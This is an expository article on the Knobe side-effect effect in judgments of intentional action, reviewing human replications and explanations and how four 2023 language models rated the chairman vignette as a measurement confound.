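# The side-effect (Knobe) effect as a confound in measuring AI attributions of intention

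## What the side-effect effect is and how it is measured

The side-effect effect is a pattern in how people judge whether someone brought about a result intentionally. When an agent expects an action to have a side effect but does not act in order to bring it about, people tend to call the side effect intentional if it is harmful and unintentional if it is helpful. Many writers call this the Knobe effect, after the philosopher Joshua Knobe, who described it in his 2003 paper *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*. The paper became a founding example of experimental philosophy, which uses surveys and experiments to study how people apply concepts such as intention, knowledge and cause. Researchers now give language models stories about such side effects to study the models' judgments of the people in them.

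In Knobe's story, a company's vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new program will raise profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he does not care at all about harming the environment, that he wants as much profit as he can make, and that they should start the program. They do, and it harms the environment. The other version is the same except that the program helps the environment and the chairman says he does not care at all about helping it. Summaries tend to leave out another difference, which appears in the original wording reprinted in a 2024 post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog. The vice-president uses "but" to connect profit with harm and "and" to connect it with help.

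Knobe gave the story to 78 people in a Manhattan park, each of whom read only one version. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had intentionally harmed the environment. Of those who read about the help, 23% said he had intentionally helped it.

The result is odd because the story separates three things that usually go together: wanting an outcome, foreseeing it, and being judged by others to have brought it about intentionally. The chairman wants profit and says the environment plays no part in his decision, but he foresees the effect on it because the vice-president has just told him. If people called an outcome intentional only when the agent wanted it, they should answer no to both versions. If foresight were enough, they should answer yes to both. Neither rule predicts a large majority for yes in one version and a large majority for no in the other.

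### Terms and the harm–help gap

A vignette is a short written story followed by questions about the people in it. Its valence is whether the outcome is good or bad. Stated intent is the purpose that the vignette explicitly gives the agent. In both versions of the chairman story, the chairman seeks profit and is indifferent to the environment. Stated intent excludes anything readers infer beyond the text, and some explanations of the effect assume that readers infer different things about the chairman in the two versions. The environmental outcome is a foreseen side effect because the chairman expects it but does not act in order to produce it. An intention rating is the answer, on a scale or as yes or no, to a question such as "Did he intentionally harm the environment?"

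The harm–help gap, written Δ, puts the effect into one number:

Δ = mean intention rating for harmful side effects − mean intention rating for helpful ones

When answers are yes or no, each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0, so the mean is the share of people who said yes. For Knobe's data, Δ is 82 − 23, or 59 percentage points. If his 78 respondents split evenly between the versions, the standard error of the difference is √(0.82 × 0.18/39 + 0.23 × 0.77/39), about 9 points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 41 to 77. The interval is well above zero, but it is wide, so the size of the effect remains quite uncertain.

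Δ also discards information, so researchers should always report the two means with it. A gap of zero could come from people who call both outcomes intentional, call neither intentional, or answer at random. A gap of 59 points could come from means of 82% and 23% or of 60% and 1%.

Studies that use a rating scale often also report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the answers (their typical spread around the mean). Psychologists conventionally count a *d* of 0.8 as large. Because *d* has no units, it can be compared across studies that use different scales. But it also depends on how much respondents disagree with one another, which causes problems when the respondent is a machine.

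### How firm the human finding is

A study of 78 park visitors is weak evidence on its own, but the side-effect effect was larger when *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) tested it again. The project repeated 28 published findings, using protocols that other researchers had reviewed in advance, with 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Each participant received about half of the studies. Only about half of the findings held up, and the median effect size fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications.

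Klein and colleagues had 7,982 usable respondents for the chairman story and replaced Knobe's yes/no question with a seven-point scale. The mean rating was 5.34 for harm and 2.17 for help, so Δ was 3.17 scale points out of a possible 6. The standardized effect size, *d*, was 1.75, compared with 1.45 in Knobe's data, and was the second largest in the project. About 95% of the individual samples showed a statistically significant effect, and none showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The effect's size varied across samples by more than chance would produce, and it was one of three effects in the project whose size differed reliably between samples from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries and samples from elsewhere.

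In *Estimating the reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, Cova, Strickland and colleagues had 20 research teams in eight countries repeat a representative sample of 40 experimental philosophy studies published between 2003 and 2015. About 70% of the studies replicated. Knobe's replicated by the project's pre-registered criterion, according to *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications. The effect is large enough to appear in a classroom exercise. In 2024, master's students at the University of Oldenburg took a German translation of the story around their campus, and one group, which surveyed 54 people, got a test statistic almost identical to Knobe's, as The Experimental Philosophy Blog reported.

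All of these were convenience samples, made up of whoever was in the park, on the campus or in the participant pool. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) removed that weakness for Germany in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, accepted in March 2026. They placed the story in the 2023 wave of the Innovation Sample of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey that recruits private households at random. They randomly assigned 1,152 people to the harm version and 1,143 to the help version, and the two groups matched closely on age, sex, education, income and personality.

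In the harm version 90.5% said that the chairman had acted intentionally, and in the help version 7.5% did. Δ is therefore 82.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 80.6 to 85.2. That is 24 points more than in Knobe's park survey. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues found no earlier study of the chairman story with a higher share of yes answers for harm, and only one with a lower share for help. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from such comparisons, since the earlier studies differ in language, country and date, and about half of them have confidence intervals wide enough to overlap with the German ones.

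The questionnaire asked respondents to rate how much blame (or praise) the chairman deserved, from 1 to 6, before they answered yes or no about intention. Assigning heavy blame first may make people more likely to say yes to the next question, so the order could explain some of the extra size of the effect, but it could hardly explain the whole effect. Mean blame in the harm version was 5.18, and mean praise in the help version was 2.44. The 110 people who denied that the harm was intentional still gave the chairman 3.70 points of blame on average, so for them blame did not require intention.

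In the survey, first-generation immigrants were 9.6 points less likely than native Germans to call the harm intentional and 10.7 points more likely to call the help intentional, so the gap between their two answers was about 20 points narrower. Second-generation immigrants did not differ from natives. Possible reasons suggested in the study for this pattern are language skills or moral norms that shift as people settle. The gap was 10.7 points wider among respondents in managerial jobs, 13 points narrower among those with children under nine, and 7 points narrower among members of a religious community. It was 4.7 points wider among women than men, but this difference was significant only at the loosest conventional threshold. The five standard personality traits made no detectable difference.

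These comparisons were exploratory. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues had no firm predictions about them and did not correct for the number of tests they ran, so any single result may be due to chance. Personal characteristics together explain very little, since a statistical model that uses only the version a person read fits the answers about as well as one that also uses age, income, religion and other characteristics. But the fuller model's predictions differ widely between some groups. For first-generation immigrant men with a religious affiliation and young children, it predicts 71.2% yes for harm and 42.9% for help, a gap of about 28 points. For native German women in managerial jobs with no religious affiliation, it predicts 96.6% and 1.3%, a gap of about 95 points. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues concede that the second group is too small for firm claims. Even so, "the human result" is an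 average over people who differ, so anyone who compares a language model with it has to specify which people.

At least one paper reports a failure to replicate the effect. The Persian-language *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* (roughly, "Assessing the replicability of the Knobe effect") describes a test with 416 Iranian university students and sixteen scenarios, eight harmful and eight helpful, with 26 students for each. The asymmetry appeared in none of them. Small groups are probably not the reason, because a gap as large as the German one would mean about 24 yes answers out of 26 for harm and 2 out of 26 for help, which would be easy to detect. The cause could be the scenarios, the Persian word for "intentionally" or the population, and the design does not separate them. Given the pooled evidence, the study is a reason to doubt that the effect appears in every story and every population. It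 casts little doubt on the result for the chairman story, which has been replicated in thousands of answers from dozens of places.

### When the respondent is a language model

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. A base model has learned only to predict text, and it continues whatever it receives. Developers turn it into a finetuned model by training it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Chat assistants are finetuned models. Software produces an answer by sampling, which means picking a token at random according to the computed probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A setting called temperature, *T*, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each pick by making a token's probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *z* is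 the score that the model computes for it. If the probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 90% for yes and 10% for no, then with the same model and the same story, the probability of yes is about 99% at a temperature of 0.5 and 75% at a temperature of 2.

A hundred runs of one model are therefore a poor substitute for a hundred people. The German respondents differed in age, upbringing and language. The runs share the same learned parameters and text, and differ only through random sampling at a temperature the experimenter chose. More runs give a more precise estimate of that model's tendency at that setting, but they don't measure how much people in a population disagree.

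Some researchers treat the spread of a model's answers as something like the spread of answers within a population. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) did this with four finetuned models in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*. They had difficulty with GPT-4, whose answers varied so little at the default temperature of 1 that they raised the temperature to 1.2 to see a wider range. They connect this with what Park and colleagues had named the correct-answer effect, in which repeated runs of a model give the same or nearly the same answer to a question on which people differ, much as people do when asked for the sum of two and two.

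Low variation in answers inflates *d*. In the *Many Labs 2* data, a gap of 3.17 scale points divided by a standard deviation of about 1.8 gives a *d* of 1.75. A model with the same two means but a standard deviation of 0.5 would have a *d* above 6, which could be misread as a side-effect effect more than three times as strong as in people. Almeida and colleagues found that models exaggerated human effects across the studies they repeated, partly because the models' answers varied less. Δ does not have this defect, so it is safer for comparing people with models, provided that the two means are reported with it.

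### The problem for measurement

In the German survey, changing only the valence of the side effect moved the intention rating by 83 points, enough to shift most respondents from no to yes, while the chairman's stated intent stayed the same. This effect can confound tests that use vignettes and ask whether the agent acted intentionally to measure whether a model registers what the agent is trying to do.

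This makes valence a possible confound, a factor that changes together with the one under study, so that its effect can be mistaken for the other's. If the agents who mean harm cause harm and the agents who mean well cause something good, a higher intention rating for the first group may reflect their stated purpose, the outcome, or both, and we can't tell which from the rating. If valence can change the intention rating while stated intent stays fixed, the rating does not measure sensitivity to stated intent alone.

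## Why people call the harm intentional and the help unintentional

Replacing "harm" with "help" in the chairman story changes several facts about the case at once. The outcome becomes good, the chairman no longer deserves blame or breaks a norm against damaging the environment, and readers have less reason to be upset. Any of these changes could affect the intention rating, and an experimenter who wants to keep the Knobe effect out of a test needs to know which of them does.

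Knobe's explanation is that moral evaluation is part of the concept of intentional action. On his view, people mean what they say when they call the harm intentional, and anyone who has mastered the concept takes the badness of an outcome into account when applying it. All that matters, then, is whether the side effect is morally good or bad.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman accept that people use "intentionally" this way but doubt that the usage reveals their concept of intentional action. Saying that the chairman did *not* harm the environment intentionally sounds like excusing him. Respondents who think he deserves blame therefore answer yes, since the question gives them no other way to express that blame. The help version creates no such pressure, because people give little credit for a good outcome that someone merely foresaw. Philosophers call this kind of explanation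 pragmatic, meaning that it concerns what speakers convey by choosing certain words rather than what the words literally mean.

Other researchers look at what readers infer about the chairman's mind. He expresses the same indifference in both versions, but only in the harm version does he override a reason that would stop many people. Readers may therefore infer different attitudes in the two cases. Guglielmo and Malle found that people ascribe more desire for the side effect to an agent who causes harm than to one who causes good. Ngo, Kelly and colleagues (2015) suggest in *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* that this difference may help produce the gap in intention ratings. If so, the gap depends on whether the agent breaks a norm, since we learn little about a person from conduct that conforms to one.

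Thomas Nadelhoffer and Mark Alicke attribute the effect to the reader's own reactions. In Alicke's model of blame, people react quickly to a bad outcome, want to blame someone for it, and then interpret the evidence about that person's control over events in whatever way supports the blame. Díaz, Viciana and Gomila (2017), in *Cold Side-Effect Effect*, point out that this desire to blame need not be emotional, though many writers have assumed it must be. Emotion can strengthen the desire, but a person can also evaluate someone harshly without feeling much. This distinction affects how one interprets the experiments on emotion.

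### Emotion for the harm, norms for the help

Ngo and colleagues argued that the harm answer and the help answer have separate causes. They first wrote 15 new pairs of stories modeled on the chairman story and gave them to 283 people, who rated intention from 1 to 8. The usual asymmetry appeared, but it did not correlate with any of many personality and reasoning measures. These included extraversion and the Cognitive Reflection Test (a set of problems whose obvious answers are wrong), both of which earlier studies had reported to correlate with the asymmetry.

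Their next experiment tested whether emotional strength alone could explain the asymmetry. They gave 386 online respondents the harm and help versions and a bland story in which the chairman starts a plan to raise revenue, knowing it will turn the product yellow and not caring about the color. If intention ratings depended only on the strength of people's emotional reactions, the yellow product should have received the lowest ratings. Respondents did report by far the weakest emotional reaction to it, but they rated the color change as *more* intentional than the help to the environment. Something therefore lowers the intention ratings for help, so they can't serve as a neutral baseline for harm and need their own explanation.

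For the final experiment, Ngo and colleagues scanned the brains of 20 people and analyzed the data from 16. Each person rated intention for 40 scenarios in harmful and helpful versions. After the scan, they reread the stories and rated their emotional reaction, how common such conduct is in the general population (its statistical normality), and how much blame or credit the agent deserved. In the harmful stories, a more negative reaction went with a higher intention rating (coefficient 0.44), while how common the conduct seemed made no difference (−0.03). In the helpful stories, emotional reaction made no difference (−0.01), but the rarer people thought the conduct was, the less intentional they rated it (0.20). Once the statistical model included both emotional reaction and statistical normality, whether a story was harmful or helpful no longer had a detectable effect on intention ratings.

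The brain scans were consistent with this explanation. Ngo and colleagues used mediation analysis, which tests whether data fit a chain in which one variable affects a second, which affects a third. In harmful stories, the data fitted a chain from activity in the amygdala, a region that researchers associate with emotion, to negative feeling and then to higher intention ratings. They found no such chain in helpful stories. Further analyses included moral judgment as the intermediate step. Emotion predicted blame, which predicted judging the harm intentional, while perceived rarity predicted a refusal of credit, which predicted denying that the help was intentional. In a separate survey, 76% of those who read the help version had a negative attitude towards the chairman, which makes it plausible that readers of that version were reluctant to give him credit.

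This is the most detailed account of the asymmetry, but the evidence for its causal claims is thin. The study had only sixteen participants and did not manipulate their emotions. Participants also rated intention first, in the scanner, and rated feeling, rarity and blame only afterwards, so some might have reported stronger feelings about a harm because they had already called it intentional. Ngo and colleagues also tested chains that ran from intention to blame and to credit. These fitted less well but were still statistically significant.

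Díaz and colleagues add two objections. The emotion question asked people how harming the environment made them feel, on a scale from very negative to very positive, but a respondent could answer "very negative" because they judged pollution to be bad, without feeling upset. Amygdala activity also does not establish emotion, because the amygdala responds to other things too, such as unfamiliar material.

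They also had reason for doubt because earlier researchers had found the usual asymmetry in patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who show blunted emotion on many tasks, and in adolescents with psychopathic traits. Ngo and colleagues had replied that the patients with brain damage still had an intact amygdala. Díaz and colleagues noted that both groups can also still feel anger, often to excess. Anger could therefore be the one emotion behind the effect, so they ran three studies to test this.

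In the first study, 141 people filled in a questionnaire on how easily they get angry and then read one version of the chairman story. If anger explained the effect, people who anger easily should have called the harm more intentional, but they called it slightly less intentional (a rank correlation of −0.27). In the second study, 238 people wrote about either a time they were extremely angry or their last trip to buy groceries, and then judged both versions. The median gap between their harm and help ratings on a 21-point scale was 16 points in the angry group and 17 in the other. The median harm rating was already at the top of the scale, so anger could hardly have raised it. The third study therefore used stories in which the agent causes harm while pursuing a good aim, such as a city planner who fights pollution and knowingly increases joblessness. This lowered the median to 6 out of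 8. Among 215 people, neither anger nor amusement detectably changed the intention ratings.

The main weakness of this evidence is that people felt little anger. In the second study the angry group's median rating of their own anger was 1 on a scale from 0 to 8, against 0 for the others, though they gave it at the end of the survey, when the feeling may have faded. The anger also came from people's own lives and had nothing to do with the chairman. A defender of Ngo and colleagues can argue that feelings *about the harm* drive the answer, and that unrelated anger doesn't test this. I therefore don't think the results refute the emotional explanation, but they do count against its simple version, in which angrier readers see more intention. The evidence for blame is stronger. In all three studies people who held the agent more responsible also called the harm more intentional, with correlations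 between 0.57 and 0.68, so a desire to blame that involves little feeling remains a possible explanation.

### How much the reader cares

The chairman's indifference is part of the explanation, but readers also differ in how much they care about the environment. Liao, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Intensity of Caring About an Action's Side-Effect Mediates Attributions of Actor's Intentions*, tested whether that difference affects judgments of intention. They showed students in Chongqing nine bad events, from the loss of their own job opportunities to a soured relationship between two companies, and asked which they would care about most and least. Each student then read two stories, one about each chosen subject. One group read stories with harmful outcomes, and the other read stories with helpful outcomes.

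For the subject they cared about most, 32 of 58 students (55%) called the harm intentional and 4 of 50 (8%) called the help intentional. For the subject they cared about least, 22% called the harm intentional and 24% called the help intentional, so the asymmetry disappeared. However, the stories differed in many ways besides how much the students cared about the subject. Nearly half the students chose their own job prospects as the subject they cared about most, and half chose the two companies as the subject they cared about least.

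Liao and colleagues removed that problem in a second experiment by using only the chairman story. They asked 81 students to judge both versions and to rank the same nine events.

| Concern for the environment | Students | Called the harm intentional | Called the help intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| Moderate | 50 | 34.0% | 6.0% |
| High | 16 | 62.5% | 6.3% |

The rise in the harm column is statistically reliable, but the groups at either end are tiny. The figures of 13.3% and 20% represent two and three students out of 15. The effect in the whole sample was also much weaker than in most studies, with only 36% calling the harm intentional. Liao and colleagues suspect that the Chinese word *youyi* does not mean quite the same as "intentionally".

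They prefer the interpretation that people notice a broken norm more when they care about what it protects, and that a broken norm leads them to look for someone who meant to break it. The norm need not be moral; one of their stories concerned a virus on an MP3 player. This interpretation would also fit an earlier comparison by Guglielmo and Malle, who found a gap of 67 percentage points for the chairman story but only 29 for a story about following or flouting a party's dress code. Few students care as much about dress codes as about the environment, though Guglielmo and Malle did not measure how much their participants cared about either.

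### Thinking under pressure

If the harm answer is a hasty reaction that reflection corrects, people who cannot reflect should give it more often. Zucchelli, Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual Process model*, tried to prevent reflection by occupying people's memory. Participants in Italy read eight stories, all harmful or all helpful, and rated intention from 0 to 7. Meanwhile, some had to remember dots in a grid, arranged in either a complicated pattern (high load) or a simple line (low load). A control group had no dots to remember.

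Unexpectedly, load changed ratings of the helpful side effects rather than the harmful ones. In the first experiment, with 195 people, the mean rating for helpful side effects was 3.30 without load and about 2.1 under either load, while ratings of harmful ones did not detectably change. The second experiment, with 233 people, added a six-second limit for those under load. Help ratings again fell, from 2.84 without load to 1.71 under low load and 1.89 under high load. Harm ratings did not differ significantly, at 4.97 without load, 5.13 under low load and 5.46 under high load. In this experiment, load therefore widened the gap between harm and help ratings from about 2.1 points to about 3.5, mainly because people more firmly denied that the help was intentional.

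Zucchelli and colleagues suggest that harm ratings had too little room to rise. I find this unconvincing because the mean was 4.97 on a scale that ends at 7. A different problem is that they dropped people who failed the dot task or missed the time limit, 28 in the first experiment and 43 in the second, all from the groups under load. The people who remained in those groups may have been better at concentrating than the control group, which was not filtered this way.

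Across experiments, people do consistently rate harm faster than help. Under the time limit, they took 2.7 seconds on average to rate a harm and 3.2 to rate a help, and Ngo and colleagues had found a difference in the same direction. Zucchelli and colleagues conclude that the harm answer is automatic, while the help answer involves some weighing of two similarly strong intuitions ("not so intentional" and "not intentional at all"), and that a second task easily disrupts this weighing.

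In *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?* (Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2025), much the same team asked 172 people to rate the same kind of stories and fill in two questionnaires, one on their preference for analytical thinking and one on their openness to opposing arguments. People who scored higher on either questionnaire rated the harm as less intentional (correlations of −0.34 and −0.32), as did people who took longer to answer (−0.41). None of these measures predicted ratings of help. Success at logic puzzles with believable but invalid conclusions predicted neither rating, so the pattern seems to have more to do with a preference for reflection than with skill at it.

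The two sets of results do not fully agree. Taking away people's capacity to reflect lowered only the help ratings, whereas a reflective disposition was associated with lower ratings only for harm. The questionnaire study is correlational, and reflective people may differ from others in many ways, including in what they take "intentionally" to mean. Ngo and colleagues, with a larger sample, had found no link between the asymmetry and the Cognitive Reflection Test. Together, the studies give modest support to the idea that the harm answer is partly a quick reaction that some people moderate, and they show fairly well that haste makes people deny more strongly that the help was intentional.

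### Can the effect be cancelled?

Unlike the other explanations, the pragmatic one predicts that people will stop saying the chairman harmed the environment intentionally once they can condemn him in some other way. It holds that they say so only to condemn him, and speakers can cancel what a remark merely suggests. For example, "Some of the guests left" suggests that others stayed, but a speaker can add "in fact, all of them did" without contradiction. Several attempts to confirm this prediction failed. Lindauer and Southwood (2021), in *How to cancel the Knobe effect*, thought that those attempts had offered respondents too mild a form of condemnation.

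Lindauer and Southwood tested three groups. One read the harm version and another the help version, and both rated, on a seven-point scale, the statement that the chairman did not intentionally harm (or help) the environment. As usual, people agreed less with the denial about the harm than with the denial about the help. The third group read the harm version and rated a longer statement, which said that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally but did so knowingly, is morally responsible, and deserves blame. This group tended to agree, and its ratings did not differ significantly from the help group's. Lindauer and Southwood concluded that the effect disappears when people can censure the agent strongly enough, and hence that most people never believed the harm was intentional.

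That conclusion assumes that people who agree with "not intentionally, but knowingly and culpably" agree with each half of it. They might instead have accepted the whole sentence because it was the only way they were given to hold the chairman responsible. Critics answered in *Synthese* in 2022 with three studies in which respondents to the harm version could combine the two judgments in other ways.

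In the first, 67 people ranked four statements that combined "intentional" or "not intentional" with "responsible" or "not responsible". They could condemn the chairman without calling the harm intentional by choosing "not intentional but responsible". Even so, 52% ranked "intentional and responsible" first, and 21% ranked "not intentional but responsible" first.

In the second study, 250 people rated their agreement with the same statements. Some saw all four and others saw only one. If the pragmatic account were right, people would agree less with "intentional and responsible" when they could also see a more accurate way to condemn the chairman. But its ratings were practically the same in both conditions. Of the 50 people who saw all four statements, 80% agreed that he harmed the environment intentionally and was responsible.

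The third study is the simplest and, I think, the most persuasive. The critics asked 54 people whether the chairman knowingly harmed the environment, was responsible and deserved blame before asking whether he harmed it intentionally. Although they had already condemned him, they still agreed on average that the harm was intentional, and none accepted the statement about blame while rejecting the one about intention. The German survey, which also asked about blame first, supports the same conclusion with a much larger sample.

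One result in the second study is hard for everyone to explain. Half of the people who saw all four statements agreed both that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and that he did not, so long as each claim came with the judgment that he was responsible. The critics disagree about why. Some respondents may have read the denial as "not *merely* intentionally", as in "the cook didn't make dinner but a banquet", though the grammar of the sentence makes that reading strained. Or "intentionally" may have two senses, a narrow one that requires wanting the outcome and a broad one that requires only causing it knowingly and culpably, and the word "but" may have nudged people towards the narrow sense.

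Work by Nichols and Ulatowski favors the view that "intentional" has two senses. When they asked people to explain their answers, those who said the side effect was not intentional tended to mention the chairman's motive, while those who said it was tended to mention his knowledge. They also reported that about a third of people call both the harm and the help intentional, a third call neither intentional, and a third call only the harm intentional. The German survey doesn't fit those proportions, because the gap it found implies that at least 83% of people would call only the harm intentional. So most people cannot be using a single sense, narrow or broad, in both versions. If there are two senses, the harm itself must lead people to use the broad one, and that effect would still need explaining.

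A more recent proposal also explains the effect through language, but without assuming that respondents want to convey blame. *The Side-Effect Effect and "Intentionally"* (2026), a conference abstract, describes a search of the Corpus of Contemporary American English, where "intentionally" occurs 7,511 times. The word mostly appears alongside violence, deception, theft and similar acts. The adjective it most often modifies is "misleading", and less than 10% of its uses are in positive contexts. Hearing these pairings for years might make "intentionally harmed" sound right and "intentionally helped" sound odd. Alternatively, the word's meaning may have shifted so that it partly expresses blame or emphasis.

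The corpus results are preliminary, and they may only show that people seldom ask whether a kindness was intentional because little depends on the answer. An explanation based on one word also does not easily explain the similar asymmetries that other researchers have found for "decided", "advocated" and "knew". Still, habits of word use are worth considering when the respondent is a language model, because the model could learn them from text without forming any view of the chairman.

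### A bias or a correct use of the concept

Suppose that moral evaluation does influence intention ratings. It is a further question whether people who let it do so are making a mistake.

People who defend these judgments can draw on an argument by Uttich and Lombrozo, cited by Díaz and colleagues, that it is rational to let norms guide judgments about minds because breaking a norm is more informative than keeping one. As a made-up example, suppose half of all chairmen would give up a profitable program to spare the environment and half would not. Only the second kind would start a harmful program, so starting one reveals which kind a chairman is. Both kinds would start a helpful program, so starting one leaves the odds at one half. This argument is weaker for Knobe's chairman, because he has already announced his indifference in both versions. A reader who believes him learns nothing more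 about which kind he is from what he does.

In *The Normative Function of Intentional Action*, Kelley defends the ordinary usage on different grounds. She argues that the concept of intentional action serves to direct our evaluative concern towards some of the things people do and away from others. A harm that someone knowingly causes calls for evaluation in a way that an incidental benefit does not. If the concept's function is to mark that difference, then people who call the harm intentional but not the help are applying it correctly.

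The best argument on the other side is that this way of judging intention is circular. Courts use a defendant's intention to decide how serious a crime was, and it can separate manslaughter from murder. If jurors find intention partly because the outcome appalled them, they count the outcome twice, because it also has a hidden influence on their finding about the defendant's mind. Ngo and colleagues extend this point to the doctrine of double effect, a principle in moral philosophy which holds that causing harm intentionally can be wrong even when causing the same harm unintentionally would not be. The principle cannot be fundamental if people need a moral judgment to decide what was intentional.

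This argument seems to me right about courts but inconclusive about ordinary speakers, because someone who agrees with Knobe can accept it and reply that the law needs a narrower concept of intention than the everyday one. Some of the experiments also count against the view that people are simply making a mistake. People usually correct a mistake when they notice it, yet when Díaz and colleagues showed the same respondents both versions, the median answers were still at opposite ends of the scale. The studies of reflection could support the charge of bias, but only if one assumes, as Zucchelli and colleagues do, that the logical answer to both versions is no. And people with time to think rated the help as more intentional than people under cognitive load did, which one would not expect if reflection simply led everyone to answer no.

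How one scores a language model depends on which view one accepts. A model that calls the harm intentional is making an error on one view and using the word "intentional" competently on the other, and an experimenter cannot tell which from the rating alone. The experimenter can avoid choosing between the views by holding constant whatever might produce the asymmetry, but what needs to be held constant depends on the explanation.

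| Explanation | Feature that moves the rating | What to hold constant |
|---|---|---|
| Moral evaluation is part of the concept (Knobe) | Whether the side effect is morally good or bad | The moral value of the outcome |
| "Intentionally" conveys blame (Adams and Steadman; Lindauer and Southwood) | The wish to condemn, with only one way to do it | How blameworthy the agent is, and the chance to say so separately |
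| "Intentionally" goes with bad deeds in ordinary usage (*The Side-Effect Effect and "Intentionally"*) | The verb that follows the word in the question | The wording of the question, including that verb |
| Readers infer different attitudes (Uttich and Lombrozo) | Whether the agent breaks a norm and overrides a reason to stop | The norms that apply, and what the agent disregards |
| Readers react to what they care about (Liao and colleagues) | The reader's own concern for whatever the action affects | The thing affected, and how much respondents care about it |
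| Emotion raises the harm answer and rarity lowers the help answer (Ngo and colleagues) | Feelings about the harm; how common the helpful conduct seems | Rated emotional reaction and rated commonness |
| A desire to blame, with or without emotion (Nadelhoffer; Alicke) | A negative evaluation of the agent or the outcome | Rated blame, and how likable the agent is |

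## The chairman story put to language models

Almeida and colleagues published the most detailed test of the chairman story on language models, as the first of eight psychology experiments. They tested GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 Chat 70b, finetuned models that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta released between March and December 2023. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the results are best read as a record of earlier models.

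### How the experiment worked

Almeida and colleagues requested 100 responses from each model, and each run presented either the harm version or the help version. In a system message before the story, they told the model that it was an artificial intelligence that reacts to stories on psychological scales, and instructed it to return only numbers without explaining its reasoning. The model then rated how much blame (or praise) the chairman deserved, from 0 to 6, and afterwards answered yes or no about whether he had acted intentionally. Almeida and colleagues took the question order and materials from the replication by Cova and colleagues, whose human answers they used for comparison.

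They set the temperature at 1.2 for GPT-4, 0.95 for Gemini Pro and 0.85 for Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, after a few trial runs with each. The same temperature has different effects in different models, so differences between the four may partly reflect the settings.

The models also differed in how well they followed the instructions. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro almost always returned only numbers. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 often wrote much more, and the researchers used text-processing software to extract the answers. Some of those answers may have come after an explanation, which can change a model's answer. The researchers discarded twelve responses from Claude 2.1 and one from Llama 2, all to the harm version, because they contained no valid blame rating.

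In the text that Almeida and colleagues print, the vice-president says "but" in both versions, whereas Knobe's original changes the conjunction. Their test is cleaner in this respect, because a change of conjunction cannot explain any difference between the models' answers.

### The intention answers

GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 classified the chairman's harm to the environment as intentional in every valid answer to the harm version, and his help as not intentional in every answer to the help version. Δ was therefore 100 percentage points for all three. Llama 2 also classified the harm as intentional more often than the help, but the difference was much smaller.

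Almeida and colleagues express the size of the difference as Cramér's *V*, which measures how closely two sets of categories go together. Here the categories are the version (harm or help) and the answer (yes or no), and for a table with two rows and two columns

*V* = √(χ²/*N*)

where *N* is the number of answers and χ² measures how far the counts in the table are from what one would expect if the version made no difference. *V* is 0 when both versions get the same share of yes answers. It is 1 when the version settles the answer completely. If equal numbers of respondents read each version, *V* equals Δ divided by 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where Δ is written as a proportion and *p* is the share of yes answers in the two versions together. Knobe's 82% and 23% give a *V* of 0.59, and the German survey's 90.5% and 7.5% give 0.83. The three uniform models had a *V* of 1.00, and Llama 2 had a *V* of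 0.39.

Unlike Cohen's *d*, *V* cannot grow without limit when a model's answers stop varying. But like Δ, it reduces the two shares to a single number. Llama 2's 0.39 would fit 70% yes for harm and 31% for help, or 100% and 74%. In the first case the model would roughly follow a weaker version of the human pattern, while in the second it would call most foreseen side effects intentional, good or bad. *V* is also undefined for a model that answers yes to everything, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

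The number of answers behind the published statistics is unclear. When *V* is 1, χ² should equal the number of answers, or fall slightly below it if the researchers applied the usual correction for small tables. Almeida and colleagues report χ² values between 38 and 50 for the three uniform models, which implies roughly 40 to 55 intention answers from each. That is about half of the 100 runs, but they mention discarding only 13 responses across all the models.

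Even so, uniform answers from about 25 runs per version are informative. If a model answers yes in all 25 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its underlying rate of yes is 86% to 100%. That interval includes the German rate for harm, 90.5%, so one model's answers to the harm version would not show that it was more uniform than the German public. The answers from all three models to both versions, taken together, do show this. Twenty-five randomly chosen Germans would all say yes to the harm version about 8% of the time, and another 25 would all say no to the help version about 14% of the time. Both would happen about once in 85 attempts, and three times in a row less than once in 500,000.

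### What the blame ratings add

Several explanations of the human effect, including those of Adams and Steadman and of Alicke, attribute people's answers about intention to blame. If something similar happened in language models, their blame ratings and intention answers should rise and fall together, but they did so only loosely.

| Model | *V* for intention | Blame and praise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | More of both than people gave |
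| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 1.00 | More of both than people gave; praise varied widely |
| Claude 2.1 | 1.00 | Much smaller difference between versions; praise always 3 out of 6 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70b | 0.39 | More of both than people gave |

All four models gave significantly more blame for the harm than praise for the help, as people do, but the gap was much smaller for Claude 2.1 than for the other models. The size of the gap varied strongly across respondents, both people and models, and most of that variation disappeared when Almeida and colleagues left out Claude 2.1 (partial η², the effect size, fell from 0.33 to 0.035). Despite the small gap in its moral ratings, Claude 2.1 showed the largest possible difference between the harm and help versions in its answers about intention.

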